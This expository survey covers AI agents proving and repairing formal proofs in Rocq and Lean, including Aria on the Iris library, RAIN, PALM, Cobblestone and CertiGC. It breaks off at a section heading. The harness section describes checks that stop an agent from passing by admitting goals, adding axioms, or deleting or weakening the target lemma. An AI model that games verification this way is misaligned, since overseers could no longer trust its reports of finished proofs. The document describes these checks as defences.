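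Baldur proved 34.8% of the theorems with 16 attempts at each and 40.7% with 64. If all theorems were equally hard and the attempts independent, the first figure would imply a success rate of 2.6% per attempt, and 64 attempts would prove 82% of the theorems.

The calculation fails because a 5% success rate is usually an average over easy and hard theorems. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the theorems and no chance on the rest. One attempt per theorem then proves 5% of them on average, but 64 attempts prove only about 50%. The attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, because they all come from the same model reading the same prompt. If the model misremembers a lemma's name, it will probably cite the wrong name repeatedly. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but each failure makes it more likely that the next attempt will fail too. Baldur's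 generation model wrote many exact duplicates, which the researchers removed before repair.

An error message helps because it changes the prompt. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in Lean with the goal n + 0 = n. The model tries to rewrite the goal using the commutativity of addition, and Lean rejects the step. A repair model receives the goal, the failed step and the error, and uses the lemma that n + 0 = n instead.

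Deng and colleagues added such repairs to a step search and tested it on 1,990 mathematical theorems. With eight proposed tactics per state, one repair of each failed tactic raised the success rate from 34.8% to 38.7%. Repairs take time that the search could have spent on new proposals, but when both versions had the same time limit per theorem, the one with repair still did better at nearly every limit. One repair per failed tactic gave 84–96% of the gain from three.

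Repair worked best on minor errors. It fixed 14.6% of tactics that had failed to make progress but only 1.8% of type mismatches, which often need a different approach. These figures come from a small repair model that is given one step at a time, and stronger models benefit more from error messages. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Letting the model revise its last proof helped more than any other added feature, including library search. When the model was given only its last attempt, it tended to repeat older mistakes, but it did so less when it could keep notes on its failures.

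Repair also depends on the draft it starts from. In *Prover Agent* (2025), new attempts stopped helping after about 80, and revision then proved more theorems, but only when the system had started with 50 or 100 drafts. When it started with one or ten, it proved fewer theorems than plain repeated sampling, even after 100 revisions. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) tested repair on one theorem, running it five times from each of ten wrong proofs. The choice of wrong proof affected the outcome more than chance variation between runs did. Since a revision can also make a proof worse, that paper's system replaces its current best proof only when a revision looks more promising.

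### PALM: repairing details by rule

Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024), in *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, studied what goes wrong in whole proofs before designing a way to repair them. They asked GPT-3.5 to prove 579 theorems from Verdi, a project that verifies distributed systems in Rocq, and classified 520 errors:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a fact that does not match the goal | 49.6% | Applying m = n to the goal n = m |
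| Citing a fact that does not exist | 15.2% | Getting a lemma's name slightly wrong |
| Rewriting with an equation that does not fit | 11.7% | Replacing b in a goal that has no b |
| Introducing a variable or assumption wrongly | 10.8% | Naming an assumption H when H is taken |
| Misusing a tactic | 8.5% | Using `reflexivity` on two unequal terms |
| Misusing bullets, the marks that separate cases | 3.7% | Starting the second case before finishing the first |
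| Other | 0.6% | Giving up with `Abort` |

GPT-3.5 often had the right overall plan, such as induction on a suitable variable, and got the details wrong. PALM, the system that Lu and colleagues built, therefore keeps the plan and repairs the details without calling the model again. It has four kinds of repair:

- If a cited fact doesn't exist, PALM tries existing facts with similar names.
- If a name is already taken, PALM adds an apostrophe to it. If there is nothing to introduce, it deletes the command.
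- If a case begins with the wrong bullet, PALM inserts the one Rocq expects.
- If the model misapplied a real lemma, PALM passes the lemma to a tactic that looks for a way to use it.

If these fail, PALM backtracks. It gives the current goal to CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer. If CoqHammer can't prove it, PALM undoes the last tactic and tries again on the earlier goal. Once it has undone every tactic in a case, it discards the tactic that created the case and all the other cases that tactic created.

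For example, GPT-3.5 tried to prove that a ≤ a × a for every integer a by treating zero, positive numbers and negative numbers separately. This was a good plan, but GPT-3.5 then began an induction for the positive numbers and got stuck. PALM removed the induction, and CoqHammer proved the positive case directly.

On 10,842 theorems from CoqGym, a collection of open-source Rocq projects, GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7% and PALM proved 40.4%. Without backtracking, PALM proved 6.5%, while removing any one of the four repairs lowered its success rate by less than three percentage points. Much of PALM's success therefore comes from CoqHammer, which alone proves 26.6% of CoqGym's theorems according to *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3-8B, a small model, proved 0.1% of the theorems alone and 31.7% with PALM.

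PALM is unlikely to find a proof if the original plan is wrong. Lu and colleagues examined 100 failures and found that 39 needed a tactic that was missing from the model's script. The missing tactic was sometimes induction, which neither CoqHammer nor the four repairs can supply. In 58 cases, PALM had not retrieved a lemma that the proof needed.

### Cobblestone: isolating the parts that fail

Cobblestone does call the model again, but only for the parts of a proof that failed. Rocq normally stops at the first error, so it gives no information about later cases. Cobblestone gets around this as follows:

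1. It tries CoqHammer on the theorem.
2. If that fails, GPT-4 writes four complete proofs from slightly different prompts.
3. Cobblestone runs each proof. When a tactic fails, it replaces the rest of that case with `admit`, which makes Rocq accept the goal temporarily without proof, and goes on to the next case.
4. It keeps the cases that worked and treats each admitted goal as a new theorem, starting again from step 1.
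5. When it has replaced every `admit` in one of the proofs, it puts the parts together into a complete proof.

Roughly, one test theorem is that if node i is a neighbour of node j in a graph, then the graph has an entry for j that contains i. GPT-4 split this into two claims, first that j's entry is its set of neighbours, and second that i belongs to this set. Its proofs of both claims contained errors, but the split was sound, so Cobblestone kept it. CoqHammer then proved the second claim immediately, and the first after GPT-4 supplied a step that unfolds the definitions.

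Kasibatla and colleagues tested Cobblestone on 100 theorems from each of four sources. GPT-4's training data may have included one of them, CoqGym, but the other three appeared after that data ended. They ran PALM, which also used GPT-4, 15 times per theorem to give it a similar amount of computation to Cobblestone.

| | CoqGym | coq-wigderson (graph colouring) | PnVRocqLib (logic and algebra) | coq-bb5 (busy beaver values) |
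|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| PALM | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| PALM or Cobblestone | 61% | 42% | 50% | 52% |

PALM did better only on CoqGym, by four theorems. It relies more on the first draft, so it may benefit more when the model has memorized a published proof, but the difference could also be due to chance. An average Cobblestone run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes.

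Most of Cobblestone's proofs did not need repeated splitting. It found 44 of its 48 CoqGym proofs and 31 of its 38 coq-wigderson proofs in the first round, where it already combines the working cases with calls to CoqHammer. It has trouble with proofs that are one long chain of tactics, because they have no separate cases to save. When the researchers supplied the lemmas and the first split from the human proof, the success rate rose from 38% to 52% on coq-wigderson but fell from 48% to 47% on CoqGym.

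### Combining whole proofs with step-by-step feedback

Kasibatla and colleagues also compared whole-proof writing with step search. They built a step-by-step prover with the same model and the same limit on model calls as Cobblestone, and let it use CoqHammer at every step. It proved 40% of the CoqGym theorems and 33% of the coq-wigderson theorems, compared with Cobblestone's 48% and 38%. Without CoqHammer, the step-by-step prover fell to 11% and 8%, and Cobblestone to 25% and 16%. When model calls are scarce, asking for a plan of the whole proof each time seems to work better than asking for a single step.

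When a model writes a whole proof at once, one early mistake about the proof state can make the rest of the script useless. This matters less in Isabelle's structured style, where the proof text states intermediate claims, than in scripts that consist mainly of commands. Such mistakes may partly explain why two older whole-proof systems proved under 8% of theorems in He and colleagues' tests on seL4.

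More recent agents write whole proofs but also receive the proof state where a proof fails. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits complete Rocq scripts and looks up lemmas in the project as needed. When a tactic fails, the agent receives the goals and assumptions from just before the failure, much as in step search. Like Cobblestone, RAIN also uses `admit` to get past a failed case and report errors from later ones. The Rocq agent in *ProofCoder* (2026) can keep the working beginning of a script and rewrite only the part that failed.

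Zhou and colleagues ran RAIN and the older systems with the same inexpensive 2026 model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. On 71 theorems from PnVRocqLib, RAIN proved 95.8% and Cobblestone proved 53.5%, even though Cobblestone had three times as long per theorem. The newer model improved Cobblestone only modestly over its 44% with GPT-4, which suggests that Cobblestone's fixed procedure limited its performance. On 93 theorems from CoqStoq, another collection of Rocq projects, RAIN proved 90.3% with one run per theorem, and PALM proved 65.6% with 40 runs per theorem.

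The extra feedback explains only a small part of RAIN's lead. Without the proof states and the later errors, RAIN succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with 90.9% for the full system, though it cost about a third more. Most of the advantage probably comes from letting the model search the project and revise its proof as often as time allows. Long proofs are still difficult. RAIN succeeded in 95.7% of attempts when the human proof had at most 30 steps, but in only 51.8% on the 11 theorems with longer proofs.

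## A general coding agent on the Iris library

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, comes without the kind of Rocq-specific tools that RAIN gives its model. In July 2026, Kan, Kan and Ertel reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that it had still written new proofs for all 4,257 lemmas they gave it from Iris, one of the most demanding Rocq libraries. Their system, Aria, checks the agent's work but gives it no method for finding proofs. They conclude that premise selectors, tree search and fixed rules for splitting goals are unnecessary.

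### Two trials from 2025

A year earlier, models were much less reliable at this. Bayazıt and colleagues gave five models one attempt at each of 766 theorems from two Rocq projects, with no error messages and no way to look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on theorems about Haskell's base library, proving 52%, and GPT-4o did best on Verdi, proving 31%. Both models' prompts included the earlier part of the file and the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. Without that help, their rates fell to 28% and 7%. DeepSeek Prover V2, a model trained for proofs in Lean, did slightly worse than the best general model on both projects.

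In one of the more impressive successes, o4-mini proved a Verdi theorem in four tactics by using the theorem just before it in the file, which states the contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B"). The human proof takes 29 tactics, including an induction.

In September 2025, Mike Dodds of Galois tried Claude Code on a larger job, formalising in Lean a 2009 paper he had co-written about concurrent programs. Claude Code drew up a plan, and Dodds directed the agent from stage to stage, writing almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines, roughly half of them proof.

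Dodds had to correct the agent at least once on most steps. The agent fairly often got stuck on an error and kept trying similar fixes. The mistakes that set the work back most were rare conceptual ones that Lean could not detect. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments and later relied on those comments. Dodds thought these mistakes had probably made the work slower than doing it by hand. He still predicted a "bitter lesson" for his field, in which general AI tools would make much of its careful specialist work obsolete. Kan and colleagues' claim about proof search is a version of that prediction.

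### What Iris proofs are about

Iris is a library for verifying programs whose threads share memory. The frame rule lets a proof ignore memory that a piece of code does not touch, but threads often need to change the same cell. Suppose a counter starts at 0, two threads each add 1 to it in a single indivisible step, and we want to prove that it ends at 2. Neither thread's proof can assume that the other thread leaves the counter unchanged.

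Iris handles this with ghost resources, which are records that exist only in the proof. Each thread holds half of a record, and that half contains the amount the thread has added. The shared invariant is that the counter always equals the sum of the two amounts. When both threads have finished, the halves join into a complete record of 2, so the counter must hold 2.

The four core modules of Iris define the rules that ghost resources obey, the connectives of the logic, mechanisms such as invariants, and the rules that relate code to its specification. Kan and colleagues took every lemma in these modules whose human proof ends in `Qed`, a total of 4,257 lemmas in 113 files. They deleted the proofs and ran the agent without network access or version history, so it could not look up the originals. It could still read the definitions, the lemma statements and the installed libraries.

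### What the harness checks

For each lemma, Aria tells the agent only the lemma's name. The agent opens the file, reads whatever it considers relevant and writes a complete proof. The harness then checks the agent's work at several points:

| Check | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Banned commands | Before each edit | Blocks `admit`, `Admitted` and new axioms, any of which would let the agent assume what it should prove |
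| Imports | Before each edit | Blocks imports that the file did not already have |
| Shell commands | Before each command | Blocks builds and file deletion |
| Verification | After each round of edits | Runs the proof in Rocq step by step |
| Time limit | During verification | Stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds |
| Coverage | After each round of edits | Confirms that the target lemma is still there and unchanged |
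| Style | After each round of edits | Enforces Iris's coding conventions |

When a proof fails, the harness returns the line of the failing step, Rocq's error message and the goal that was open at that point. For example, if the agent is proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" and wrongly uses P to prove Q, the harness identifies that step and returns Q as the open goal. The time limit is needed because some automatic tactics search forever without producing an error. When a tactic exceeds the limit, the harness returns the goal that the tactic was trying to prove, so the agent can try something else.

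The coverage check is needed because the kernel cannot detect that the agent has deleted or weakened a lemma. Kan and colleagues therefore argue that a sound checker is necessary but not sufficient once an agent can edit the file freely.

The agent has up to 30 retries per lemma, all in the same session, so it can see its earlier attempts and their errors. A session can cover up to six consecutive lemmas in a file, because neighbouring lemmas often have similar proofs. Kan and colleagues chose six as a rule of thumb, since a very long history slows the model down and makes the relevant parts harder to find.

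Once a proof passes, a separate agent tidies it for up to two rounds, and Rocq rechecks every version. First drafts tend to be long-winded. In one example, the agent wrote `done` line after line where the human proof closes all the routine cases with a single `try done`.

### Results on four libraries

Kan and colleagues also ran Aria on three other sets of lemmas. The first is from RustBelt, which uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe to use even though their code bypasses some of the compiler's checks. The second is from reglang, a Rocq library about regular languages that doesn't involve concurrency or shared memory. The third is from a project to rebuild Iris in Lean, and covers three files that the project had not yet ported.

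| | Lemmas | Proved | Proved at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | all | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt | 217 | all | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | all | 75.5% | 6 |
| Iris in Lean | 72 | all | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, and nobody intervened once it had started. The average lemma took a little over five minutes and the slowest took 4.7 hours. RustBelt's proofs are longer and took nearly 12 minutes on average. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription, so they report no cost per proof.

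The harness blocks build commands, so the agent cannot run Rocq itself. When a proof succeeds at the first attempt, the agent wrote it without any feedback from Rocq. The other 884 Iris lemmas, about a fifth of those proved, required error-guided repair, with an average of about 2.5 retries.

### Open and closed models

Most of these results come from Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model. To see how much depended on it, Kan and colleagues ran the same agent and harness with Kimi K2.6, an open model, on the 40 lemmas of one Iris file:

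| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 40 | 40 |
| Proved at the first attempt | 72.5% | 55% |
| Most retries for one lemma | 3 | 24 |
| Total time | under two hours | about seven times as long |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, also proved all 40, but these lemmas have short proofs. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often used up all 30 retries on lemmas whose proofs are longer than about 50 lines. Opus 4.7 proved those lemmas, some with proofs of more than 200 lines. Kan and colleagues do not say how many long proofs they tried with Kimi, so the size of the gap is unclear.

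Zhou and colleagues ran RAIN ten times on each of 100 theorems from CoqStoq. It succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with GPT-5.4, a closed model, at roughly $0.52 per theorem, and in 89.8% with DeepSeek-v4-flash, an open model, at roughly $0.014. With Qwen3.5-Flash, a smaller open model, it succeeded in 36.7%. For theorems with proofs of ordinary length, a good open model is therefore nearly as reliable as a closed one and far cheaper. Few of the 100 theorems have long human proofs, so we can learn little from this sample about the kind of theorem that Kimi failed to prove.

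### What the Iris developers had already done

People had already proved every Iris lemma that Aria proved in Rocq. The library's developers had spent more than a decade choosing definitions, stating lemmas and arranging them so that each follows from earlier ones. Every goal Aria's agent worked on was therefore true, and the lemmas it needed were usually nearby in the library. According to Kan and colleagues, the agent often began by finding a similar lemma and adapting its proof.

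Proving lemmas is only part of formalising a theory. Dodds also lists working out the concepts, expressing them in the proof assistant's language, breaking large theorems into lemmas and finding out why something fails. His worst problems with Lean usually came from an earlier choice of definition rather than a single proof. The definition had made a later theorem false or unprovable, and he had to rewrite much of the project. Aria's agent never faced this problem, because the definitions were fixed and known to work.

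Splitting proofs into smaller lemmas may also help. The Lean version divides the material of 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones. Aria proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas, though each version took about two hours in total. Kan and colleagues conclude that developers should write smaller lemmas. That is plausible, but the two versions also use different proof assistants, so the higher rate may not be due to lemma size alone.

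Agents have had more mixed results on theorems that nobody had proved before. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes Claude's attempt to prove in Rocq that two models of Rust's borrowing rules still correspond after a program moves a value. The project's definitions described memory as a structure with two holes, and after a move there was no general way to find the holes again. Claude's first three attempts used those definitions. In the fourth, it replaced the holes with paths through memory, which was the right idea, but it could not connect the new definitions to the old ones. After four days and more than 3,000 compilations, five lemmas were still unproved. A student then took over, kept the new definitions, simplified the connection and finished the proof in two days.

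This is one project's account, and it does not name the Claude model. The agent kept fixing tactics when it needed to reconsider the definitions. This still illustrates a weakness of error messages, which show that a tactic failed but not that the definitions are making the proof needlessly hard.

Large new proofs have gone well when a person supplied the approach. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey devised the new proof strategies, while Claude repaired proofs, extended established patterns and handled routine cases. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude produced the 7,800-line CertiRocq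 proof by adapting a 5,300-line proof about a related compiler step, which experts had written over several months.

### Could the model have remembered the proofs?

The original Iris proofs are public, so they may have been in Opus 4.7's training data, and the model could then have recalled them even with the network cut off. Bayazıt and colleagues found signs of such recall in the 2025 models. Some of the longer proofs those models wrote for Verdi were identical to the published ones. In the Haskell project, only short proofs matched, and those could easily match by chance.

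Kan and colleagues reply that Aria's proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial one-line lemmas. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But they do not report how much the proofs differ, and a proof can use different tactics and still follow a memorized argument.

Their other answer is that nobody had published Lean proofs of the 72 lemmas in the Lean experiment, so the model could not have memorised any. But it could have seen Rocq proofs of the same mathematics. In *Iris in Lean*, de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues (2026) write that their port follows the Rocq original declaration by declaration and that they intentionally keep the proofs similar.

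Carrying a proof over from Rocq to Lean still takes some work, because the Rocq version of Iris often uses a special equivalence relation where the Lean version uses ordinary equality, and this changes how rewriting steps work. The Lean result therefore shows that the agent can do more than reproduce text, but it doesn't show that the agent could have found the arguments without having seen them.

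Zhou and colleagues ran a stronger test with RAIN on Parcas, a Rocq project about the running time of parallel programs. Its developer first uploaded it on 29 May 2026, about five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model they used. RAIN's success rate was 93.3% on Parcas and 89.8% on the older CoqStoq projects. Claude Code with the same model scored 88.4% and 85.7%. If memorised proofs explained most of RAIN's success, its success rate should have been much lower on Parcas.

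The Parcas theorems may be easier, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have learned general proof patterns from similar projects. But human experts rely on such patterns too, and a developer with a new project would want the model to know them. Since a weaker model did this well on a project it had almost certainly never seen, memorisation probably explains only a small part of Aria's results.

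Tests like this soon go out of date because later models may train on Parcas. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) makes this point about fixed benchmarks in general and presents a system that generates new verification tasks instead.

### Is hand-designed search unnecessary?

Kan and colleagues support their claim by comparing Aria, which proved every theorem, with earlier Rocq systems, which proved 12% to 48%. On reglang, Rango and similar provers proved only about one theorem in eight. But the earlier systems used older and much weaker models. Kan and colleagues did not run Rango's or Cobblestone's search with Opus 4.7, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from removing the search and how much came from the better model.

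Studies that use the same model throughout mostly support them. RAIN proved far more than Cobblestone with the same DeepSeek model, and Yao's single agent beat tree search with the same GPT-5.4. *ProofCoder* also compares two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on 200 proof obligations that a verification tool generated from C programs. The ProofCoder agent, which decides when to look things up and how far to backtrack, proved 60%. AutoRocq, which follows a more restrictive procedure, proved 47% at about twice the cost.

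The ProofCoder experiments also suggest that letting the model keep the parts of a proof that work matters much more than the size of each step. The agent proved 119 obligations when it wrote one tactic at a time and 120 when it wrote whole proofs, but only 81 when it had to start over after every error.

ProofCoder's 60% also contrasts with Aria's 100%. Nobody had written proofs for ProofCoder's obligations or prepared lemmas leading up to them, and some may be impossible to prove. The agents also had tighter budgets than Aria's.

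RAIN makes it possible to measure what proof-specific design adds to a general agent. Besides returning the goal at each failure, RAIN indexes the project's definitions and lemmas in advance for the model to search. Zhou and colleagues compared it with general coding agents on the 100 CoqStoq theorems:

| Model | General agent | Successful attempts, general agent | Successful attempts, RAIN | RAIN's saving |
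|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 24.2% | 36.7% | 52% of tokens |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | 89.8% | 49% of cost |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | 92.7% | 17% of cost |

RAIN's design helps the weakest model most. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's agent Codex succeeds slightly more often than RAIN, although it costs more. This is partly a ceiling effect, since success rates above 90% leave little room for improvement. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports a similar trend on mathematical exercises in Rocq. Its purpose-built tools beat an established set by 15 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, eight with Sonnet 5 and four with Opus 4.8. They still added at least 30 points over a control setup with every model tested.

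Strong models therefore still benefit from good tools, even if the choice among good tools matters less. This benefit also qualifies Kan and colleagues' description of Aria as a general agent with only a thin layer around it, because Aria's harness returns the open goal after each failure, as RAIN does. When Zhou and colleagues removed only that feature from RAIN, its success rate fell by about three percentage points and its proofs took longer. Kan and colleagues did not test Aria without the feature.

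The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, with a strong model, a fixed procedure for choosing the next step or restarting a proof usually does more harm than good. Designed methods may still help with theorems that have long proofs, where RAIN often fails. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a separate method to break such theorems into smaller goals for RAIN to prove. That method would then do some of the planning that Kan and colleagues want to leave to the agent.

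## Repairing proofs after the program changes: the CertiGC garbage collector

The agents in the Iris experiments proved lemmas about definitions that stayed the same, but working software changes constantly. Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* describes how companies such as Amazon recheck their proofs automatically when someone edits the code. The proofs usually still pass after small edits. After a larger restructuring, they often fail even if the new code has no defects, and a specialist then has to rebuild them by hand. There are too few such specialists to do this for most software.

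Ringer (2021), in *Proof Repair*, quotes a 1977 critique according to which there was "no reason to believe" that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. Even experts still struggle to repair proofs after a change. Ringer and a colleague recorded a month of work by eight intermediate and expert Rocq users. One expert made the same small change to a series of definitions and lemmas, then gave up on four of the five lemmas whose proofs broke. When users fixed a broken proof, about 75% of the time they changed something earlier in the file, such as a specification.

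### Four kinds of change

*Mostly Automated Proof Repair for Verified Libraries* (Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey, 2023) distinguishes changes to data types, specifications and program code. Upgrades to a library or the proof assistant are a fourth kind.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the proof script |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Someone reorders the cases in a type's definition | `induction` produces its goals in a different order, so later tactics run on the wrong ones |
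| Specification | Someone strengthens a theorem | Its own script no longer fits, and proofs that cite it receive a different fact |
| Program code | Someone rewrites a loop | Tactics that follow the old code get stuck, and the old loop invariant may be false |
| Library or prover version | A lemma gets a new name | Scripts cite names that no longer exist, or a tactic behaves differently |

Ringer illustrates a changed specification with `zip`, a function that pairs up the elements of two lists. The original theorem is that if the lists have the same length, the result has that length too. The stronger version drops this condition and gives the length of the result as the minimum of the two lengths. A proof that used the original theorem now needs an extra step to show that the minimum of two equal numbers is that number.

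Upgrading a proof assistant can break proofs in a project whose own code hasn't changed. Version 8.7 of Rocq redefined the function that converts integers to real numbers, which broke 18 proofs in the standard library and many more in other projects. The developer who made the change proved a lemma relating the old conversion to the new one, and could then fix a broken proof by rewriting with it. Other users had to find out for themselves what had changed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists similar problems in Lean, including new syntax, restructured library definitions and tactics whose behaviour changes between versions.

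### Carrying an old proof across: swapped list constructors

Ordinary proof automation uses only the current version of a project and searches for each proof from scratch. Ringer defines proof repair as automation that also uses the difference between the old and new versions. It first works out what changed, then uses that information to fix the broken proofs. Baldur's repair model, by contrast, uses only a failed attempt and its error message.

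For example, suppose a theorem used to conclude that n ≤ p + 1 and now concludes that n ≤ p. Proofs that relied on the old conclusion now fail, even though the new one is stronger. Ringer's first tool, Pumpkin Patch, compares the old and new proofs of the theorem and extracts a short proof that n ≤ p implies n ≤ p + 1. Developers can use this patch wherever they need the old conclusion.

A second tool, Pumpkin Pi, handles changes to data types. A list in Rocq is either `nil`, the empty list, or `cons a l`, which puts the element a in front of the list l. Suppose a developer swaps these two constructors in the definition:

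```
Inductive list (A : Type) := nil | cons (a : A) (l : list A).   (* old *)
Inductive list (A : Type) := cons (a : A) (l : list A) | nil.   (* new *)
```

Both definitions describe the same lists. But consider the theorem that adding the empty list to the end of l gives l, written l ++ nil = l. Its proof is almost the same as the proof that n + 0 = n:

```
induction l as [ | a l' IHl'].
- reflexivity.
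- simpl. rewrite IHl'. reflexivity.
```

Rocq presents the cases of an induction in the order of the constructors, so the swap affects every line:

| Tactic | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| `induction` | The names a, l' and IHl' go to the `cons` case | The names go to the `nil` case, which has nothing to name |
| First `reflexivity` | Proves nil ++ nil = nil | Meets cons a l' ++ nil = cons a l' and fails |
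| `rewrite IHl'` | Uses the assumption that l' ++ nil = l' | Meets the `nil` case, which has no such assumption |

Here the fix is easy to see, but it is hard to automate by editing the script. Ringer points out that even a six-line script has 720 possible orderings, and that reordering the lines isn't enough because the names after `induction` must move as well. Pumpkin Pi therefore works on the proof term that Rocq builds from the script. In the term, an induction is a function call that takes one proof for each constructor. Slightly simplified, the calls look like this, where P is the claim:

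```
old:   list_rect P nil_case cons_case l
new:   list_rect P cons_case nil_case l
```

To get from the first to the second, the tool finds a function that converts old lists to new ones and another that converts them back. It proves that converting a list and then converting it back returns the original list, whether it starts with an old list or a new one. These functions determine which old constructor corresponds to which new one. The tool then replaces each constructor in the old proof term with its counterpart and puts the cases of each induction in the new order.

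The kernel checks the resulting term, and another program turns it back into a script that a person can maintain. The repaired script has `induction l as [a l' IHl' | ]` and handles `cons` first. Pumpkin Pi can repair the standard library's whole list module this way, and the developer can then delete the old type.

Besides reordering, the method works for any two types whose values correspond one to one. For instance, a list paired with its length corresponds to one vector, a list whose type includes its length. An engineer at Galois used Pumpkin Pi while verifying code for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The tool translated definitions from a clumsy machine-generated format into a readable one, and later translated the finished proofs back. The engineer reported that the tool took time to learn but was worth it later.

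### Sisyphus: repairing proofs about changed code

Pumpkin Pi does not help when someone rewrites a function's code without changing its types. Gopinathan and colleagues built Sisyphus for this case. It repairs Rocq proofs about OCaml programs, which can use loops and modify memory.

One of their examples is a library function that copies a sequence into an array. The old version computes the sequence's length, fills an array with copies of the first element and then overwrites them from left to right. This evaluates the sequence twice, which can be slow. The new version goes through the sequence once, collecting its elements in reverse order, and then fills the array from right to left. For the input 1, 2, 3, the arrays develop as follows:

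| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| After one pass | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 3 |
| After two passes | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| After three passes | 1, 2, 3 | |

To verify a loop, the proof needs an invariant, a fact that holds before the loop and after every pass. The old invariant is that the beginning of the array matches the input as far as the loop has got, and the rest still holds copies of the first element. This is false for the new version, in which the matching part grows from the end. The two invariants nevertheless have similar parts, and Sisyphus uses the old one to find the new one:

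1. It builds an outline of the new proof from the structure of the new code and leaves a gap for the invariant.
2. It runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares their variables. Here, both loops end with the same array, so it matches one loop to the other.
3. It removes parts of the old invariant and fills the gaps with functions and values from the old proof and the new code. This produces a large number of candidates.
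4. It tests the candidates on real runs. The candidate "all elements are equal" holds for 3, 3, 3 but fails at 3, 2, 3, so Sisyphus discards it.
5. It puts a surviving candidate into the outline and tries to prove what remains with automatic tactics. Whatever they can't prove is left for the user.

The tests in step 4 come from a proof, already in the library, about how this kind of loop behaves. That proof contains the points at which the invariant must hold, and Sisyphus turns them into executable checks. Running a check is much faster than attempting a proof, which matters because the parts in this example could combine into about 620 billion candidates. Sisyphus finished this example in 58 seconds.

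The researchers tried it on 14 changed programs, ten of them from popular OCaml libraries. It found valid invariants for all 14, and four needed no further work. For the other ten, a researcher completed the proof by hand in at most 18 minutes each, or about an hour and a half in total. Specifying and proving the original programs had taken about 26 hours, roughly half of it on the proofs. The saving is probably smaller than these times suggest, because adapting an old proof by hand would also be faster than writing the original, and the researchers did not time that.

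### What these methods cannot handle

Both tools need the old proof to contain nearly everything the new one requires. Gopinathan and colleagues describe another version of the array function that collects elements in batches. Its invariant needs an operation that flattens a list of lists, which the old proof doesn't contain, so none of Sisyphus's candidate invariants can be right and the repair fails. Sisyphus also requires the specification to stay the same.

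Pumpkin Pi has trouble when a type gains new information. In Ringer's user study, a developer added a constructor for Boolean values to a small programming language and swapped two existing constructors. The tool repaired the proofs after the swap, although the original scripts would still have worked. It could also carry the old definitions over to the larger language, but this saved no time, and the resulting functions were inefficient. Someone still had to supply the part about Boolean values.

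Neither tool can recognise that an assumption behind the old proof has become false and choose a replacement. CertiGC needed this kind of repair, which requires understanding what the program is for.

### A garbage collector whose main assumption became false

A garbage collector frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach. CertiGC is a collector written in C, with a Rocq proof that it preserves everything the program can still reach. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex helped repair that proof after the collector gained support for mutable objects.

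CertiGC sorts objects into generations by age, because most objects become useless soon after the program creates them. To collect generation 0, the youngest, it starts from the roots, which are the pointers the program is using directly. It follows them to young objects, copies every one it reaches into an older generation and discards the rest. It saves time by not searching the older generations.

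This is safe only if no older object points to a younger one. The original proof assumed this, which was reasonable for programs that never modify an object. In such programs, a new object can only point to objects that already exist, so pointers always lead from younger objects to older ones.

Mutable objects break this rule. Suppose object x is in generation 2, and the program changes field k of x to point to y, a new object in generation 0. If x holds the only pointer to y, a collector that ignores older generations will miss y and discard it, although the program can still reach it through x.

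The extended collector therefore keeps a remembered set for each generation. When the program makes an older object point to a younger one, code called a write barrier records the location of the pointer, here (x, k), in the set for generation 0. When collecting generation 0, the collector treats the recorded locations as extra roots, so it finds y.

The proof needed a new invariant to match:

```
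old:  for every pointer e,
        generation(source of e) <= generation(target of e)

new:  for every pointer e,
        if generation(source of e) > generation(target of e),
        then location(e) is in remembered_set(generation(target of e))
```

Under the new invariant, an older object may point to a younger one as long as the remembered set contains the location of the pointer. Keeping the old assumption would have made the proof easier, but the result would have covered only programs that never use the new feature.

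### What Codex did and what people did

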